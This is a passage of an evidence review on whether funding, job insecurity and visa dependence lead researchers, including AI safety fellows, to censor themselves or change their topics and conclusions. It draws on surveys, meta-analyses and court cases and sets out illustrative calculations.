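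One cautious coauthor may be enough to get a word removed. But economists choose their coauthors, and some may have moved their sensitive projects to teams with less to lose. That would produce the same pattern even if no one gave up a project. The overall mix of teams barely changed after 2024, but that doesn't show which teams took on the sensitive papers.

It is also unclear how much research disappeared along with the words. About half of the drop came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, but neither that half nor the rest is statistically significant on its own. For the environment, flagged words fell by about 1 point, while the share of papers discussing the subject fell by only 0.1 points, so some economists may have kept the topic and renamed it. The study counts vocabulary rather than opinions, and a paper that avoids the flagged words may still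 report the same finding.

### Researchers who kept their grants

Word counts can't show why an author changed an abstract. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, asked researchers directly after an earlier political controversy. In July 2003, Congressman Patrick Toomey tried to withdraw money from five National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants, four of them for research on sexual behavior. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. That October, a congressional staffer mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later claimed credit for the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and nobody on the list lost funding.

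Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers two to three years later, then surveyed all 162 affected by the controversy. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. One researcher, for example, replaced "sex workers" with "women at risk". Another 7% said they had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% said they had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them.

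Four people changed their careers. Two left posts where they had to raise their own salaries from grants and took research jobs with guaranteed pay, one moved abroad, and one left academic research.

Most of those who changed their wording considered the changes cosmetic, and NIH project officers often recommended them. Some researchers told Kempner that the officers' suggestions came close to asking for a different project. Funders' staff who give such advice may be trying to protect applicants, but the applicants still learn which subjects to avoid.

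Over half of respondents thought that the NIH had become less willing to fund research on sexual behavior, but only a third thought that the controversy had made them less likely to get NIH money. Kempner argues that they expected to keep their funding because they had already censored what they proposed. Asking people whether they feel threatened can therefore understate the pressure on them, because those who have adapted most may feel safe.

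They also lacked good alternatives to NIH funding. A quarter said they were now more likely to look for money elsewhere, but 74 of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again. In interviews, they said that only federal grants could support projects as large as theirs.

The controversy also strengthened some people's resolve. About 10% felt pride at being on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. But even researchers who called the list a badge of honor kept censoring their applications.

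Kempner had no comparison group of researchers who were not on the list, and she relied on people's own accounts of why they had changed. But her response rate is unusually good. Even if none of the 80 people who didn't reply had removed any words, the people who did remove words would still make up about a quarter of everyone she contacted.

### Are the most junior researchers the quietest?

The largest survey gives some support to the idea that academics without permanent posts censor themselves most. *Silence in the Classroom* (Honeycutt, 2024) reports the results of this survey, which was run by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech advocacy group. FIRE emailed 112,510 faculty members at 55 US colleges and universities in spring 2024, and 6,269 (5.57%) took part. It defined self-censorship as keeping quiet about certain views for fear of social, professional,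 legal or violent consequences. About 20% of respondents said they were likely to censor themselves in choosing research topics, 27% in academic publications, and 56% in email, on social media or elsewhere online. Those without tenure, the permanent appointment that protects US professors from dismissal, were more likely to censor themselves in every professional setting.

The James G. Martin Center (2025), a think tank that writes about higher education, reports that 34% of untenured faculty at least occasionally hid their political beliefs, compared with 28% of all respondents. This implies a figure of about 25% for tenured faculty, assuming that everyone from associate professor upward has tenure. That nine-point gap is much smaller than the one between conservatives (55%) and liberals (17%). Holding an unpopular opinion seems to matter more than lacking a permanent post.

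The wording of the question may widen the gap between ranks. FIRE asked how often people hid their beliefs from other faculty "in an attempt to keep your job". A tenured professor who hides the same beliefs to avoid being shunned could truthfully answer "never". The wording can't fully explain the gap, because untenured faculty also reported more self-censorship when FIRE used its broader definition. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Academic Freedom Under Strain as One-Third of Faculty Report Growing Restrictions* describes another national survey in which faculty in less secure posts also felt significantly more restricted.

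Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, found no such gap between tenured and untenured professors. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychologists at 133 universities, and 470 answered at least some questions. They presented ten controversial claims, for example that evolution has given men and women different psychological characteristics. For each claim, they asked the psychologists to imagine the topic coming up at work and then, "how reluctant would you feel about sharing your beliefs on this topic openly?" On a scale from 0 to 100, tenured professors averaged 40.0 and untenured ones 40.6. With groups of about 310 and 100 people, the survey would probably have detected a real gap of more than about six points.

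| Study | Measure | More secure or senior | Less secure or junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycutt | Hide political beliefs to keep their job | about 25% (estimate) | 34% |
| Clark and colleagues | Reluctance to share beliefs, 0 to 100 | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| Rohner and colleagues | Change in use of flagged words, by author's own university | −1.8 points | −2.4 points |
| Kempner | Self-censorship after the NIH controversy | no obvious difference | no obvious difference |

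The last two rows are weak evidence that rank makes no difference. Kempner warns that her sample may be too small to reveal a difference. Among the economists, each figure has a margin of error of 3 or 4 points, so juniors could have cut back much more than seniors, or less. Rohner and colleagues also count anyone up to 12 years past the PhD as junior, which puts many tenured professors in the same group as doctoral students. When they classify papers by team instead, the order reverses, with a drop of 3.3 points for senior authors and 2.6 for junior ones.

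Clark and colleagues suggest that tenure made no difference because it doesn't protect against the consequences professors fear most. Their respondents worried more about attacks on social media and ostracism by peers than about dismissal. In the earlier rule, tenure reduces L (what a researcher stands to lose) by protecting her salary, but her reputation, grants and friendships are still at risk.

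Some of that social pressure comes from junior researchers. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023), a review also led by Clark, cites surveys from the US, Britain and Canada in which 43% of PhD students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings, compared with between 9 and 25% of academics.

Senior researchers may also feel threats to funding more sharply because they manage the money. Sundstrom, Olivant and Brewe (2026), in *Existential dread*, asked physicists how recent changes in federal science funding had affected their research. The 54 associate professors were the most negative, followed by the 96 graduate students and postdocs and then the 104 undergraduates, though over half of each group called the effect negative or very negative. The professors worried mainly about grants and the people they employed, while the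 younger respondents worried about their next job.

Factors other than rank could also explain this order. The professors answered in July 2025, close to the first cuts, while the undergraduates answered in January 2026, after Congress had approved fairly small cuts to the NSF's budget. All the professors also held large grants from a private foundation, which may have lessened the effect of the cuts on them. The survey questions were about damage to research, not self-censorship, so the results can show only that senior people have something to fear.

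We can learn little from these surveys about people in posts as short as a fellowship. FIRE left out graduate students, and only 6% of the respondents who gave their age were under 35. Clark and colleagues surveyed only faculty. Even an untenured professor typically has a contract for several years, so the small or absent gaps between professors don't show that fellows speak as freely as their mentors. The claim that the most junior people are the most silenced may still be true, but it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

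### What happens after tenure?

If insecurity keeps researchers quiet, some of them should become bolder once they have permanent posts. For *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job*, Doerfler, Forte and colleagues (2021) interviewed 17 academics, journalists and activists about online harassment. One interviewee, a computer scientist, described avoiding risky subjects and working on "really boring" things until becoming a tenured full professor. Another took on a sensitive project alone to keep students out of danger, so the students were absent from it because of their professor's caution rather than their own.

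But researchers can also stay cautious after their jobs become secure. Two people who had been harassed, one as a PhD student and the other as a postdoc, later became faculty members and still deliberately avoided the kind of work that had provoked the harassment. By then they may also have built their careers on other subjects, which would make it hard to go back even if they were no longer afraid.

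These are a few recollections from people Doerfler and colleagues found largely through personal contacts, and the threat came from strangers online, not a funder. Still, they suggest that waiting until people are secure could miss some self-censorship, because they may keep avoiding a subject out of habit.

### Who answers a survey about silence?

Most people invited to these surveys never answer. In 2024, the research organization Ithaka S+R invited 135,284 faculty members to a survey that included questions on academic freedom, and 3.9% completed it. Ithaka S+R's *Perceptions of Academic Freedom in Teaching* notes that those who answered the questions on academic freedom were mostly over 45, and about half had tenure. In FIRE's survey, 1,746 people, or 35% of those who answered the question, said they had recently toned down their writing to avoid controversy. They made up 1.6% of everyone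 FIRE invited.

Survey results can be badly misleading if people who censor themselves are either more likely or less likely than their colleagues to respond. Suppose that 20% of professors censor themselves. If they are twice as likely as their colleagues to respond, they will make up 33% of respondents. If they are half as likely, they will make up 11%. A larger sample doesn't reduce this error, because the two groups still respond at different rates.

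Surveys are likely to overstate self-censorship when their invitations appeal to people with a grievance. FIRE's 2022 survey invitation mentioned both FIRE and free expression, and Hot Air's *Majority of faculty at four-year colleges fear losing their jobs* (2023) points out that this may explain why the survey had more conservative respondents than some other faculty surveys. In FIRE's 2024 data, conservatives were three times as likely as liberals to hide their political beliefs, so attracting more of them would raise the overall rate of self-censorship.

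Broad wording can have a similar effect. People asked how likely they are to censor themselves may report things they would hesitate to say, even if the occasion never arises. Some may also count everyday compromises. Kempner observes that all researchers shape their proposals to suit funders, and she uses "self-censorship" only for silence that followed the political controversy. Without a limit like this, ordinary grant writing would count as evidence of fear.

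The University of Michigan Faculty Senate (2026) reports that at least half of the faculty who answered a February 2025 survey were censoring their teaching, but someone who avoids an argument with students may still publish freely. FIRE's respondents were much readier to censor themselves in class (42%) than in choosing what to study (20%).

Other errors make silence look rarer than it is. One professor told FIRE it took two weeks to find the courage to fill in the survey, and others presumably never did. People may also have forgotten projects they abandoned, or told themselves the projects were uninteresting. And people who sincerely changed their views under social pressure have no self-censorship to report.

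Faculty surveys also miss everyone who has left. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey that asked young scientists about their plans after the first funding cuts. The respondents were 916 PhD students and postdocs in biomedical labs (Agarwal, *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*). Barely half expected to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than recalled expecting to six months earlier. The share who expected to remain in the US fell from 93% to 72%, though Sadun cautions that people often don't act on such plans (Harvard Gazette, *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S*, 2026).

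These scientists were reacting to lost money and prospects, and the figures do not show that they wanted to leave in order to speak freely. But if even a few leave for that reason, later surveys of faculty will not include them. Reported self-censorship could then fall even though the remaining researchers are no freer to speak.

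## Do funders' interests change what researchers study and conclude?

Funding may change what a researcher writes even if she never censors herself. A funder may pay for one question and reject another, or choose her because her methods tend to give certain answers. Surveys that ask whether she stays silent about her views miss these effects because she isn't withholding anything. The evidence comes from comparing the work that different funders pay for, and the best of it comes from drug studies.

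### Drug trials

Many clinical trials address nearly the same question, and most disclose their funding, so analysts can pool the results and compare them by sponsor. Lundh and colleagues (2017) did this with 75 papers in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers together compared more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that it worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence as moderate in quality for the first ratio and low for the second. Their estimate for side effects is too uncertain to be useful.

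Weaker methods don't seem to explain the gap. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on standard checks such as how they assigned patients to treatments and how many patients they lost track of. They did better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often (a ratio of 0.83).

The standard checks can miss a sponsor's decision, made before the trial began, about what to compare its drug with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Doctors may learn nothing from such a trial about whether a competitor's drug is better, even if the trial is flawless.

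Part of the gap may exist because a company has usually seen early results before it pays for a large trial, and has already dropped its worst drugs. The pooled ratios can't separate this effect from bias.

A second source of funding may make a trial's results less likely to favor its industry sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 more recent trials with industry funding. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders. The two groups may have tested different kinds of treatment, so this doesn't prove that the extra funders caused the difference.

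### Who chooses the question?

Alice Fabbri and colleagues looked at an earlier stage, the choice of what to study. Their 2018 review, summarized that year in the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed*, covers 36 articles. Nineteen show that industry tends to favor research on things it can sell. Food companies, for example, typically fund studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product, rather than whole diets. Seven use internal documents to show that tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies planned research agendas that would support their policies and protect them from lawsuits. The other ten report researchers' experiences, including a tendency to move toward applied work after taking industry money.

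Fabbri's group also studied projects sponsored by food companies. About 40% were about lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, compared with 10% for highly processed food. Only Coca-Cola and a research center run by Mars had published enough detail to analyze, so the figures may not represent the whole industry. Even if all the exercise studies are correct, someone who read them all might still underestimate the harm done by soda.

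It is less clear how far company money has changed university research overall. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* notes that studies disagree about this and that many rely on interviews or surveys. These methods can miss a funder's influence on a researcher's choice of topic, because she may not notice it herself.

### The price of a new topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. The NIH lets scientists propose almost any medical research, but it also reserves some money for calls on particular subjects. Myers used text-comparison software to measure how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier publications, then looked at who applied, across 20 million scientist-call pairs. Scientists were more likely to apply if the call offered more money or was closer to their past work. Myers compared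 these two effects to estimate how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic, after allowing for the additional competitors that a better-funded call attracts.

It takes a lot of money to change what scientists study. Getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation, a fairly small change of direction, takes about a fourfold increase in the funding she can expect. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a close next project, and a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that such a move would take an extra $1 million per year.

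These are established scientists with specialized knowledge and sometimes pieces of equipment that cost over $100,000 each. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) stresses that the high price of redirecting scientists applies to people who have already begun their careers. A new fellow has little past work to abandon, so a funder can probably influence her first topic for little money. Afterward, the difficulty of changing direction may keep her there. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2023), report that the changes of direction in the NIH data lasted. If fellows behave similarly, a stipend for a few months could shape what someone studies for years, but nobody seems to have measured this.

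There is also little research on how people decide whether to take a funder's money, according to *The 'snowball effect'*, a study of researchers who had alcohol-industry funding early in their careers.

Funders' influence over topics can be useful. NIH staff told Myers that they issue these calls to fill gaps in neglected areas. The calls also attract more productive scientists, which may outweigh the extra cost. Funders of AI safety fellowships could make a similar case, since one of their aims is to draw researchers into a neglected field.

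### Company money in AI research

For the best-known count of company funding in computer science, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked the websites of 267 professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received such money at some point. The other 118 had not published enough information, so the true share of all 267 could be from 29 to 73%. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and support during graduate school, 84% of professors with known histories had a financial tie. But *The Grey Hoodie Project* does not compare what the funded and unfunded professors wrote.

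Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that among nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences, the share acknowledging industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. Other researchers cite industry-funded papers unusually often, so these papers probably have disproportionate influence. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about a third of peer-reviewed papers on language processing, but takes no position on whether that is a problem.

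*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 383 papers on AI safety and reliability from five AI companies with 795 from six US universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from the universities. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to publicize harms from products already on sale.

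However, both groups mostly neglected such harms. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. Outside researchers can rarely see how people use deployed models, which may explain the low figure for universities. The study also compares employers, not funders, and some university researchers probably had company grants. Someone who worries mainly about future AI systems might think the companies chose the right topics.

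*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of funding on topics. It examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. Only 20% of the 295 papers, or about two in five of those with a tie, mentioned one anywhere. Disclosure is patchy in AI policy too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of one policy article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies.

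Bak-Coleman and West's team sorted the papers into five subjects. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work, and about average in the other three subjects. We would expect this pattern if companies directed attention away from their products and toward their users. But researchers already interested in users may have been more willing to work with companies, and the team acknowledges that it can't prove companies redirected the research.

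### Influence without instructions

A funder can change a body of research without telling anyone what to write. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can do this just by choosing whom to support, a process it calls "industrial selection".

Funding can change what a field concludes even when every scientist reports her results honestly. Suppose 100 scientists study whether a product is harmful. Half use a method that finds harm in 20% of studies, and half use one that finds it in 60%. If each writes one paper, 40% of the papers report harm. If the product's maker then funds only the first group and doubles its output, 50 of the 150 papers report harm, or 33%. If universities hire people in proportion to how much each group publishes, two-thirds of the next generation will use the first method. If the company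 keeps doubling that group's output, the share of papers reporting harm will fall to 28%.

In cardiology, drug companies supported researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and those researchers often became prominent as a result. A fellowship that accepts one applicant in twenty could similarly make researchers who share its selectors' view of AI risk more prominent in AI safety, whatever that view is.

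Funders can influence research just as subtly by choosing which questions get studied. Anthropic's fellows are unlikely to study a question that no one on its staff thought worth pitching. Companies in other industries have used this choice to shift blame. Fossil fuel companies, for example, sponsored work on carbon footprints, which emphasizes what consumers do.

A funder can also mislead readers by leaving some results unpublished. Suppose a company tests 20 ways to reduce hate speech, and none of them works. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect. If the company publishes only a test that looks successful, readers will think it has found a solution. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team knows of no published research by Facebook on interventions that failed. In a fellowship, a mentor could cause the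 same problem by losing interest in a project that found nothing.

Researchers also have some freedom in interpreting and framing results. Meta's researchers once counted benefits to users' well-being as significant if p was below 0.1, a lenient standard. In a later collaboration with academics on the 2020 election, an experiment found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. The correction is good practice, but a company that applied a looser standard to benefits than to harms could make its product look better without changing the data.

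### Is a foundation like a drug company?

A foundation that wants to reduce the risk from AI has more reason than a drug company to want the research it funds to be accurate. A drug company makes money when a trial favors its drug, at least until someone shows that the trial was wrong. The foundation usually earns nothing if a fellow concludes that the risk is high, and if the fellow is wrong, it may spend its next grants on the wrong problem.

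The staff of a philanthropic funder may have argued for years that AI is dangerous, and they could lose some of their reputation if research suggested otherwise. Some philanthropic funders also have investments that research could affect, such as the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI.

Researchers who study conflicts of interest disagree about whether to treat beliefs like money. Lisa Bero, the Cochrane review's senior author, and Quinn Grundy argue against it in their 2016 article *Why having a (nonfinancial) interest is not a conflict of interest*, which the National Academies cite in their work on research independence. Even on that view, a foundation's beliefs can still affect which fellows and questions it funds. Strauss and colleagues' study of AI companies also had foundation funding, including from the Omidyar Network. We have no reason to think this changed their findings, but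 a strict count of funding ties would include it.

| Funder | What it could gain from a particular result | Evidence on topics | Evidence on conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and device makers | Sales | Prefer products they can sell | Favorable conclusions 1.34 times as likely |
| Social media companies | Sales, less regulation | Ties common in research on users, rare in research on platforms | No comparable estimate |
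| AI companies | Sales, less regulation, reputation | Their own papers favor alignment and testing before release | No comparable estimate |
| NIH | No profit | Small shifts take about four times the expected funding | No comparable estimate |
| AI safety foundations | Usually no profit; perhaps reputation or the value of investments | No estimate for fellows | No estimate for fellows |

The NIH's calls show that a funder with nothing to sell can still change what researchers study. It is much harder to say whether a nonprofit funder changes what they conclude, because the strongest evidence on conclusions concerns company funding. AI safety researchers also rarely study the same question in the same way, so nobody can pool their results as Lundh and colleagues pooled drug studies.

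Company fellowships resemble the drug case more closely. A fellow at Anthropic who tests whether Claude deceives its users is studying her sponsor's product on its computers, and she may hope to get a job there. But her sponsor's interest is less predictable than a drug maker's, because the company might benefit from evidence that its model is safe or from the discovery of a flaw it can fix before customers notice. And if she publishes her methods and the model is publicly available, other researchers can repeat her experiment far more easily than they could repeat a drug trial.

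## Does a visa tied to one post make researchers quieter?

If a fellow who needs a visa speaks her mind, the employer or program that sponsors it might dislike her views and stop supporting her. The government might also dislike them and cancel the visa, even if her sponsor still supports her. Finding a second sponsor would protect her from losing the first one's support, but not from the government. The better evidence that people stay quiet concerns fear of the government, though it comes mostly from arguments about Israel and the Palestinians, not about AI.

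### Which permissions depend on one sponsor?

MATS brings non-American fellows to Berkeley on J-1 visas. According to MUSC, a medical university in South Carolina, a J-1 visitor needs a sponsor approved by the US government and must take part full time. The sponsor has a lot of control. Its officer can extend a researcher's stay by updating a government database, with no application to the immigration service, according to *Coalition of Organizations Files Suit Challenging the End of Duration of Status* (2026). A researcher has 30 days to leave after she completes her program, but she doesn't get those 30 days if the sponsor terminates it. She can move to another J-1 program only if her current sponsor releases her record. Some J-1 visitors must also spend two years in their home country before they can get a work visa or permanent residence.

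In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that would take part of this decision away from sponsors. J-1 visitors and F-1 students would get stays of at most four years and have to ask the immigration service for more time. A judge gave universities nationwide preliminary relief from the rule (Anderson, *Judge Blocks Immigration Rule Limiting Students to Four Years*, 2026), but higher courts could still overturn the judge's decision (Times Higher Education, *Trump’s four-year visa cap blocked in courts*, 2026). If the rule survives, a J-1 researcher who needs more time will have to satisfy both her sponsor and the government.

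Graduates of US universities on F-1 visas are less tied to one post. Under a scheme called optional practical training, they can work for a year after their degree, or for three years in science and engineering. The permission comes through the university, so a graduate can leave one employer for another if the new work relates to her degree. But she can be unemployed for no more than 90 days of the first year, and if a fellowship ends early, the days she then spends without work count toward that limit.

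Employers use the H-1B visa for most skilled staff and the O-1 for people with "extraordinary ability". Both require a petition from an employer, though an agent can file one O-1 petition covering several employers. If the job ends, the worker can stay for up to 60 days or until her authorized stay runs out, whichever comes first. *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026) adds that this period does not itself authorize her to work. The immigration service can shorten the period, but the law firm Seyfarth says it rarely has.

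A fellow has these 60 days to find a new sponsor, change to another visa or leave. The US immigration service (USCIS) warned in an archived page, *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment*, that some laid-off workers wrongly assume they can only leave. A fellow who makes this mistake will think she depends on her sponsor more than she does, and she will decide whether to speak based on that belief.

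The 60-day grace period may also disappear. Homeland Security proposed abolishing it on September 11, 2026, and comments closed in November, but NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026) lists no effective date. *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that some workers would then be subject to deportation as soon as they stopped working for their sponsor. A second proposal would end the immigration service's general practice of deferring to its own earlier approval when the facts have not changed (NoticeWatch, *Removing Deference to Prior USCIS Determinations of Eligibility*, 2026). A researcher might then be denied an extension even if her employer was happy with her.

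Britain offers both tied and untied work visas. A Skilled Worker visa covers a job with one licensed employer. If the job ends, the Home Office usually cuts the remaining stay to 60 days, and a new employer has to sponsor a new application. Someone with a Global Talent visa has no sponsor and can change jobs, freelance or not work at all. Most applicants need an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society, which usually requires a recommendation from an established researcher. Petitions for the American O-1 visa also rely on expert letters. A fellow may therefore need the goodwill of senior people to get a Global Talent or O-1 visa, but with a Global Talent visa she needs it only once.

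| Route | Tied to | If the post ends early | Moving to another post |
|---|---|---|---|
| US J-1 | Approved program sponsor | No 30-day period if the sponsor terminates the program | Current sponsor must release her |
| US F-1 practical training | University | Up to 90 days unemployed in the first year | Any employer with work related to her degree |
| US H-1B | Employer | Up to 60 days | New employer must petition |
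| US O-1 | Employer or agent | Up to 60 days | Usually a new petition |
| UK Skilled Worker | Licensed employer | Usually 60 days from the Home Office's notice | New sponsor and application |
| UK Global Talent | No employer | Nothing changes | Free to move |

### A second sponsor may cost $100,000

In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers coming from abroad. A judge voided it the following June in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*), and in July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump extended the policy to September 2027 anyway. Even if the courts revive it, the fee would not apply to people who change employer or switch to an H-1B inside the US, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration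 Monthly* (2026). But it may apply to someone who has to collect her visa abroad, which gives a researcher another reason to stay where she is.

A separate proposal, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), would matter more to fellows already in the US. It would add a $103,265 fee to every petition that counts toward the annual H-1B limit. Universities and some nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the limit, and most exempt petitions would escape the fee, according to Legal 500. AI companies are not exempt. Suppose a researcher at an exempt nonprofit falls out with her director and looks for work at a company. The company would normally have to get her selected in the annual H-1B lottery and then pay the $103,265. If her record is strong enough, it might try for an O-1 instead. Large AI companies can afford the fee, but a small start-up may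 prefer to hire a citizen.

### What the programs offer

MATS's visa policy makes fellows in Berkeley more dependent on the program than fellows in London. MATS provides J-1 visas for fellows in Berkeley but no visa support for those in London, who must already have permission to be there or get it themselves. A J-1 fellow also cannot work part-time to keep another job, because MATS allows part-time work only for fellows who are remote, are in Britain or don't need a J-1.

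One J-1 category, for short-term scholars, allows a stay of at most six months (National Academies, 2025). That covers the 12-week MATS program but not the program plus an extension of 6 to 12 months, so a fellow in this category would need a different status to complete the extension in Berkeley. But MATS lets fellows do the extension remotely, with a stipend, if their mentor endorses it. A fellow who loses her right to stay in the US could therefore keep her project, but without her mentor's endorsement she may lose that too.

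Anthropic has told applicants to its fellowship that it cannot sponsor visas for fellows, so they need their own permission to work in the US, Britain or Canada. Many people can't apply as a result, and those who get in don't depend on Anthropic for their visa. A fellow on practical training, for example, depends on her university. The pressure to stay quiet may come later, because Anthropic hires many of its fellows and does sponsor visas for full-time staff. For a fellow whose practical training is about to run out, a job offer from Anthropic could also be a way to stay in the country.

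### Does the fear of losing a sponsor keep people quiet?

Few researchers have studied speech directly, so the evidence comes mostly from job changes. Hunt and Xie (2019) used a national survey of US graduates in *How Restricted Is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* and found that skilled workers' moves between employers rose sharply when they got permanent residence. Some had presumably been staying in jobs they wanted to leave.

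A 1992 law gave permanent residence to Chinese students who happened to be in the US at the right time, which allows a cleaner comparison. In *Permanent Visas and Temporary Jobs* (2012), Lan found that eligible PhD graduates became less likely to take postdoctoral posts. This suggests that some foreign graduates take temporary research jobs partly because they have no secure right to stay. If the same is true of fellowships, researchers with the weakest alternatives may be among the keenest to apply. Drawing on interviews with foreign postdocs and faculty in the US and Britain, Cantwell and Lee similarly concluded in *Unseen Workers in the Academic Factory* (2010) that foreign and domestic postdocs do not have equal career opportunities.

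Temporary visas probably weaken researchers' bargaining power, but they don't necessarily make researchers quieter. Someone who can't leave a post also has more reason to try to improve it, which may mean complaining. A direct test would compare how often postdocs with and without temporary visas contradict their supervisors or report mistreatment, ideally before and after some of the visa holders get permanent residence.

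To see how large the effect could be, suppose two fellows on year-long contracts earn $6,400 a month, the rate MATS pays, and both privately think their mentor's favorite method doesn't work. One is a citizen. The other has an O-1 visa through the program and would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if she lost her post. The citizen would need four months on average to find a similar post, and the visa holder eight, because only half the suitable employers would sponsor her. If offers arrive at random at a steady rate, her chance of getting one within 60 days is 1 − e^(−2/8), or about 22%.

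The citizen would lose four months' pay, or $25,600, if she lost her post. Suppose the visa holder would lose the same pay, plus $40,000 in moving costs and lost prospects if she had to leave the country. With a 78% chance of having to leave, her expected loss is 25,600 + 0.78 × 40,000, or about $56,800. If speaking is worth $2,000 to each of them, then by the earlier rule the citizen speaks if she thinks the chance of losing her post is below 7.8%, and the visa holder speaks if she thinks it is below 3.5%.

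If the government abolished the 60 days, her limit would fall only a little further, to 3.0%, because in this example most people can't find a sponsor that quickly anyway. The effect would be greater for a researcher with several interested employers, who could probably have found a sponsor in that time.

Only the stipend and the 60 days in this example are real figures. Hunt and Xie's result gives some support to the assumption that visa holders find it harder to change jobs, but not to the search times used here. The idea that fellows weigh their remarks this way is an inference.

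### When the state objects

In March 2025, the Trump administration began arresting and trying to deport non-citizen students and academics over pro-Palestinian activism. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued in *AAUP v. Rubio*. Fifteen witnesses testified at a nine-day trial that July, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Files Notice of Cross-Appeal*. The institute is one of the organizations that brought the lawsuit.

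Nadje Al-Ali, a German professor at Brown University, testified that she had canceled research travel to Lebanon and Iraq and stayed away from protests after the first arrests. She also dropped a planned article, a feminist critique of Hamas. The government was unlikely to deport anyone for criticizing Hamas, so her caution had spread from one set of opinions to the whole subject. Megan Hyska, a Canadian philosopher at Northwestern University, testified that she had scaled back her activism because she thought public dissent might endanger her immigration status.

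Both professors were permanent residents, so they could have stayed in the country even if they had lost their jobs. If they had reason to be afraid, a more secure visa would not fully protect a fellow whose views the government disliked.

Judge William Young ruled on September 30, 2025, that the policy violated the First Amendment. In January 2026, he declared it unlawful and ordered the government to stop arresting, detaining and deporting non-citizen members of the two associations for pro-Palestinian advocacy. He called the policy "viewpoint-discriminatory" and said it was intended to chill protected speech, according to AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars*. Few AI safety fellows are likely to belong to either association, so the order probably gives them little direct protection.

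Both sides appealed. The plaintiffs want a permanent block on the policy and argue that it still has a chilling effect on campuses nationwide (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Urges Appeals Court to Uphold Ruling Invalidating Trump Policy*). The appeals court had all the written arguments but had not set a hearing date as of the institute's last update (Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*).

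The trial produced unusually good evidence that particular people changed what they wrote and did, because they testified under oath and government lawyers could question them. It can't show how common this was, because the plaintiffs chose the witnesses and had little reason to call professors who had carried on as before.

### How many researchers are afraid?

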